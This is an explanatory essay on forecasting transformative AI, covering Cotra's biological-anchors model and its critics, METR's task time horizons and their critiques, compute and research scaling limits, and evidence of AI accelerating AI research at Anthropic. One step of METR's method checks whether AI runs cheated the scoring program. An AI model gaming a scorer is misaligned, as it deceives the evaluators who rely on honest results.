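Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six programs that recognise objects in photographs, released between 2012 and 2019, until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months.

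The study measured how much computation researchers needed to match a level of performance first reached seven years earlier. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks and have more left to find at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown's paper also included a harder task, translation, where the computation needed to match a leading system had fallen 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year.

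Cotra then slowed the estimate further by assuming that the computing power needed would halve every two to three years instead of every 16 months. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on the photograph benchmark, while no one could work directly on a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her slower rate increased the time needed for the twelve orders of magnitude from 24 years to 31, and the choice of study added about eight more years.

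Later estimates of algorithmic progress in language models agree fairly well with each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That rate probably overstates progress at the frontier, since developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models. Still, there is no agreed value for the rate of algorithmic progress, the parameter that contributed most to the error in Cotra's date.

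### How the critics fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means human-level AI). He argued that the anchors had no real connection to what a computer would need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolation in 1900 could not have revealed how to build the aeroplanes of 1920. If current methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, he added, researchers would find better ones before then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had once offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030.

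Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander credits him for that, but thinks the reason was the fast growth of the existing approach, not a new approach.

The blogger Nostalgebraist correctly complained that the result of Cotra's model rested on one or two parameters that she had given little attention. He mentioned, almost as an aside, that one of these was algorithmic progress, which she had estimated from a single source. He also objected that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law has turned out not to matter much, because effective compute grew so fast for other reasons.

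Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. He wanted a range of possible values for each, and expected algorithms to improve faster than she did, though he had two more years of data. On the figures above, if Cotra had treated her own rate, the rate for image classifiers and the later rate for language models as equally likely, her forecast would have given a one-third chance to each of about 2051, 2044 and 2036. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

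Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to estimate a rough latest date for transformative AI. If developers can build it by brute force in a given year, they may well find a cheaper way sooner. The evidence so far fits that reading well. However, Cotra also published a median date, and readers treated it as a median rather than a latest date.

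### The argument over Alexander's defence

Alexander concluded in February 2026 that one badly estimated parameter, algorithmic progress, had ruined an otherwise good model. A reader replied in the comments that social pressure might have determined the forecast instead. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had little freedom in choosing the figure because she had used the only usable study at the time. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast in several other ways without raising algorithmic progress.

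The reader's point shows that Cotra had more freedom than Alexander acknowledged, but it doesn't show that she used it to please anyone. Her model required so many judgements that she could have arrived at 2035 or 2060 in good faith.

Alexander also argued that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Other critics disagreed. They argued that a method that counts the computation of nematodes no longer bears on its subject, and that averaging its result with better guesses only hides the problem. Cotra's weights support Alexander on the median. The anchors below the medium-horizon one add up to 30%, and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30%, so the median falls within that anchor whether or not the evolution anchor is included. But the higher anchors and the 10% held back for still higher requirements account for most of the probability she gave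 to dates after 2052.

They also disagreed about reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. These models use more computation each time they run because they work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 even though it took less computation to train, and critics regarded reasoning as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander thought the change was too small to count, and noted that Cotra's model did not measure it. The framework still works with a higher growth rate if reasoning counts as algorithmic progress, but if it counts as a new paradigm, Yudkowsky was right about the cause as well as the date.

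## What does the growing length of the tasks AI can do predict?

Moravec and Cotra extended trends in the computing power that goes into AI. Since 2025 many forecasters have instead extended a trend in the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The *AI 2027* team called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. As in other curve-crossing arguments, forecasters reason that because the length doubles every few months, it must soon reach a month, a year or whatever mark they think matters.

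### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group finds it:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically. The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
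2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. Take the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two.
3. Let the AI attempt each task six times, and check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the results, with the AI's chance of success falling as the human time rises.
5. Read off the human time at which the curve passes 50%.

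If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and h is the horizon, the fitted curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The logarithm log₂ counts doublings, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right-hand side is 1.4 and the AI succeeds 80% of the time. On a four-hour task it succeeds 20% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two were further apart for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

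A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people. The AI usually finishes several times faster. An AI with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

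### How fast has the horizon grown?

METR found in a 2025 paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it repeated the analysis with a larger suite of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days for those periods, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

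METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. The table applies each rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had a horizon of one hour. A working month is about 167 hours.

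| Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected horizon, November 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 9 hours | February 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 29 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10-fold | 55 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | 140 hours | December 2026 |

Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours). The long-run trend predicted less than a quarter of that length, and the steepest predicted more than three times that length. All the trends are based on much the same measurements, but the dates they predict for tasks that take a working month range from now to early 2029.

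Horizon estimates are also least reliable at the long end of the scale. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not give trustworthy horizons above 16 hours. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a model solves most of the tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The November suite reaches further, but most of its human times are estimates too.

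### Did growth peak in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data supported a levelling-off just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. On that fit, growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared.

A logistic curve can only double once after its inflection point, which lies at half its ceiling. If the inflection came in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 85 to 110 minutes, the ceiling would be about three to four hours. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, seven weeks before the paper came out, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the horizon has doubled between four and five times since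 the supposed inflection.

The S-curve had fitted past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues computed these errors on the horizon itself, while METR fits a line to its logarithm. On the raw scale, almost all of the squared error comes from the models with the longest horizons. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about twelve times as much squared error as missing GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes by a factor of two. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss adds about fifty times as much squared error as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max miss. Ge and colleagues had in effect fitted their curve to the latest few models, whose horizons had risen in a nearly straight line for a year.

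They also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. Their second model multiplies the contributions of two technologies, the basic language model and the newer training in reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Suppose three technologies each double the horizon every year while young. Together they multiply it by eight a year, then by four once the first levels off, and by two once the second does. Growth stops when the third levels off. Staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time if new technologies keep arriving. Their fit put the inflection point for the basic language model at November 2024 and the one for reasoning at June 2026.

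With both inflections past, the horizon should be nearing a ceiling, but METR's November update found no slowdown. The general idea could still be right, since growth may well depend on new breakthroughs, but nobody can use it to date the end of growth without predicting when the breakthroughs will stop.

METR responds to proposed logistic fits by saying that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small differences in the early data of any S-curve lead to very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. Ge and colleagues wrote that the data could not rule out either view, and that they wanted to expose how fragile the exponential forecasts were. The forecasts did prove fragile, though they were mostly too low rather than too high.

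### What forecasters expected

The horizon did not leap in 2025 as some people had expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's post read the steepest line in *AI 2027* as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

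For 2026, the risk was forecasting too low. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent acceleration was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if it was still possible to measure.

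The outcome so far, about 40 hours, is at the upper edge of her January range. Her January median was too low by less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the latest pace. Reaching her March guess would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months, so it looks too high unless the newest models are far ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Her January forecast, a compromise between the long-run trend and the recent one, has been closer so far than her March forecast, which followed the recent trend.

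### Is an hour worth the same all along the scale?

Extending the line to a month assumes that each doubling of task length means the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart.

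Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out results better than the straight-line method on all twelve measures they tried. The estimates changed most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall within the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled it, the points nearly coincided with METR's. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability with a misleading axis label. But that doesn't help much in predicting when the horizon will reach a month, because no one knows whether the scale is flat, straight or steep beyond the longest tasks. A flat stretch there would let the horizon jump from a week to a month with little real progress, while a steep one would slow its growth.

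The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. METR discards failed attempts and treats the average of the successful ones as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on the logarithmic chart shifts by the same distance and the slope doesn't change.

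A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a crossing date by little more than four months at the current pace. A bias in how METR assigned tasks could shift the date more. If its best people did the hardest tasks, the human times for the long tasks would be too short and the slope of the trend would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Human time is an even less reliable measure of task difficulty for AI outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An earlier METR study of video understanding, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that human time poorly predicted whether the AI would succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical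 programming problems and concluded that the resulting horizons summarize performance on one benchmark rather than a fixed property of a model.

### People and programs on the same clock

An older METR benchmark, RE-Bench, compared human experts and AI programs under equal time limits. It consists of open-ended machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. In the original November 2024 results, the best AI programs scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the programs at 32 hours. The programs wrote and ran code faster, but the experts made better use of extra time.

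Here the curves plotted scores against working time, and they crossed at somewhat less than eight hours. The crossing has since moved to longer time budgets, and the best AI score passed the experts' level during 2025. METR's time horizon of a working week suggests that people have also lost their lead at 32 hours, at least on tasks with a clear score. However, that horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is not the same as a higher score in the same time.

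### The gap between the tests and real work

Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check quickly, so it has helped most in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research idea was worth pursuing. In its own data, Epoch AI also found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics.

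In November METR added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design a new test of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs good enough. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models made some progress on the design task. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year before. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend to them.

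Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. Naam, whose solar forecasts had been too cautious, thinks that AI forecasts are far too bold. OpenAI and Google had released data on how well their models do the work that employees give them. Faisal reports that the horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's figures for the same models on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

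Naam took those longer horizons from a conversion of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure them, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also lists critics' objections, including that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees assign would fail whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest. With the β of 0.7 used earlier, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. This effect is too small to explain all of the 33-fold gap, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the kind in METR's original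 suite.

The size of the gap matters less for a forecast than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and the gap roughly tripled. If that continues, dates taken from the benchmark will be wrong by far more than 18 months. However, four months is a short record, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

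### How long a task is long enough?

Forecasters also disagree about how long the horizon has to be. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that few tasks of a month or more would pass this test. Debugging one fault is a job for one person, but a team can divide a large software project into pieces of a few weeks each. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out.

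A 50% horizon of 40 hours is one doubling short of 80 hours, although "reliably" means succeeding more than 50% of the time. A working year of 2,000 hours is more than five and a half doublings away, or about 20 months at the current pace. Cotra doubts that the division of labour will fully work, because the people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that they never write down. She suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months, or about 330 hours, which is three doublings beyond the present horizon.

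## Can AI progress outrun diminishing returns to money, chips and research?

The length of tasks AI can do has grown exponentially while companies have multiplied the money, chips and electricity they put into it. Companies can't multiply those inputs forever. But they are also using AI to do more of the research, which could keep progress going after spending slows, unless ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

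### What each tenfold increase buys

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about one "GPT" of improvement, roughly the jump from one numbered version of OpenAI's GPT models to the next. A tenfold increase therefore produces about a third of that jump, whether a company starts from a small model or a large one. Because the returns are logarithmic, steady progress requires exponentially growing inputs.

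Those inputs are still growing fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, and they have since raised their plans. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the IEA expected almost 3% by 2030. Data may be the scarcest input. Epoch AI estimated the stock of useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

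In 2024 Epoch AI also estimated that these limits would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Power and chips were the tightest limits. The computation in the largest runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate it takes a little over seven years to grow 10,000-fold. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the trend should reach the limit in about 2030.

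Training compute could not keep growing at the same pace through the 2030s. Suppose a training run in 2030 costs $200 billion and the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years. Another 10,000-fold increase in compute over the following seven years would raise the cost of a single run to more than $250 trillion, over twice what the world economy now produces in a year.

### The 2030 window

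Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that human-level AI would come "this decade or bust". Todd made a similar argument in 2025. They argue that companies are benefiting from changes they can make only once, such as raising their budgets from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions and moving to chips designed for AI. Either AI reaches human level while these gains last, or progress slows sharply around 2030.

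The table shows how much growth in effective compute might slow. At the recent pace, physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.8-fold a year. The slower rates in the table are assumptions.

| Growth per year | Effective compute per year | Years per "GPT" |
|---|---|---|
| Computation 3.6-fold, algorithms threefold | 10.8-fold | 2.9 |
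| Computation 1.3-fold, algorithms threefold | 3.9-fold | 5.1 |
| Computation 1.3-fold, algorithms 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 8.7 |

The last row is there because researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

A slowdown in the growth of computation would push back the forecast date for human-level AI without ruling it out. Suppose the computation needed is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next twelve tenfold increases. On the present trend, human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by late 2032. If growth drops to 2.2-fold a year at the end of 2030, the chance of arrival by then is about a third, and the 50% point moves to 2036. The chance in any one year falls from about 9% to 3%. On these assumptions, human-level AI is still twice as likely to arrive after the slowdown begins as before it.

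People who doubt the window point to revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies that earn more can buy more chips, so the money may last longer than forecasters assumed. But two more years of eightfold growth from the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic passed in July would bring them to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy.

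80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a way past the limit on chips. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker could earn $20 or more an hour, so investors would spend trillions on making more chips. This investment would come only once AI could do the worker's job, so it is a reason to expect fast growth after AI reaches human level, but it wouldn't help AI get there before the money runs short.

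*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted an earlier slowdown. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which could grow unusually fast because it started from a tiny share of companies' computation. Once that share became sizable, growth in the time horizon would probably return to its slower pace, in 2026 or 2027. The November update showed no slowdown, so half of the forecast period has passed without one.

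Reinforcement learning may also run short of problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raised this as an obstacle to AI that improves itself. Companies can write more of these problems or have AI write them, but this is hard for work that no program can grade.

### When ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the number of researchers in a field with the progress they made. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster.

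To apply this to AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a model can do with a given amount of computation, and let L be the amount of research labour. A common model is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

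If people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate n, progress settles at a steady rate too. L^λ then grows at λn and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, so the two cancel out when A grows at (λ/β) × n. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, which makes λ/β about 5. For the whole American economy, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of about 0.3.

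AI researchers change the equation because their number depends on A. On a fixed set of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, and the model becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The results below assume that the first doubling takes six months.

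| λ | β | λ/β | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |

Ten doublings at an unchanging pace would take five years. In the upper row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into seven and a half years, which is impossible for any real process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to get from one better model to the next also shrinks rapidly towards zero. But training a large model takes weeks or months. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

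Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. Their estimates for other kinds of software were mostly above 1 but relied on poorer data. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Self-improvement would fizzle out quickly at 0.4 and turn explosive within a few rounds at 3.6.

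Economic history contains one such feedback loop. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth describes how more ideas once led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas, so that growth sped up over thousands of years. A simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BC reaches infinity in 2047. But from about 1880 the demographic transition cut the link from output to people, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person a year. AI could restore the link, because a company that earns more can run more AI researchers. The history also shows that such a loop can run for thousands of years and then break unexpectedly.

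### Do experiments limit research?

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model that includes this sets research input equal to the square root of the product of labour and experiment computing. Doubling labour alone then raises research input by only 41%, which halves λ. If a field's λ/β is 1.6 when labour and computing grow together, it falls to 0.8 when only labour grows, and the loop no longer sustains itself.

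The limit is stricter if labour can't replace computing at all. Once every chip is busy, extra AI researchers would only lengthen the queue of experiments. But they might also choose better experiments, run smaller ones or find bugs before they waste computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that labour could readily replace computing, but the result reversed when they accounted for frontier experiments needing ever larger models. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to decide which version is right.

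Two METR researchers reviewed the obstacles with seven economists in July 2026. Besides experiments, they looked at shortages of data and of computing power for training or running models, and the possibility that AI improves at research but not at much else. Any of these could cause an acceleration to fade, but they didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation.

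### The speed-up at Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began studying that effect from inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

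The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

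METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. The pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, so if that guess is right, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

A 1.7-fold or twofold pace implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the steps:

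1. Training computation did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers now need to be about ten times as productive to keep up the pace.

Anthropic's employees informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, but such reports deserve caution. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that they were working even the equivalent of four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code by the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Cotra's result is also sensitive to the starting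 figure. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same method gives an initial labour gain of about threefold.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger who had questioned Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress, offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost from training models to reason, a year later. No one attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI was too weak to do that in 2024.

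If reasoning training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new, steeper slope, whereas if AI research caused it, the slope should steepen further as the models improve. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to what sustains the pace now.

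Outsiders can't check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The doubling of benchmark progress at Anthropic is therefore fairly well supported, but the share due to AI is an informed guess by a few people who saw the data. Both findings concern well-specified tasks, and the gain on messier work may be smaller, as with time horizons.

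### How *AI 2027* has fared

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its coding early in 2027, uses that to speed up research and has superhuman AI by the end of the year. The scenario is faster than the authors' median forecasts, as Kokotajlo has pointed out. His was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. By then they had also built a new model, which gave later dates. In the comments on that model, their research group, the AI Futures Project, confirmed that Kokotajlo's own date for automated coding had moved from 2027 to about 2029, and readers discussed a headline date of 2031.

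METR's findings reversed the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

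Several methods gave roughly this date. Extending the recent growth of the models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI does gives late 2027. Extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and the team says METR's report influenced it most. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, most of these dates are too early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. He worries that some forecasters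 are overreacting to METR's report, though he agrees with the direction in which they moved their forecasts and thinks they should have made much of that change months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though Anthropic had reported at least 1.5 six weeks before METR did.

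Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, according to the philosopher Dan Williams in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). That scenario mostly described a trend continuing, while the dates in *AI 2027* depend on a trend speeding up.

### What could still hold AI back

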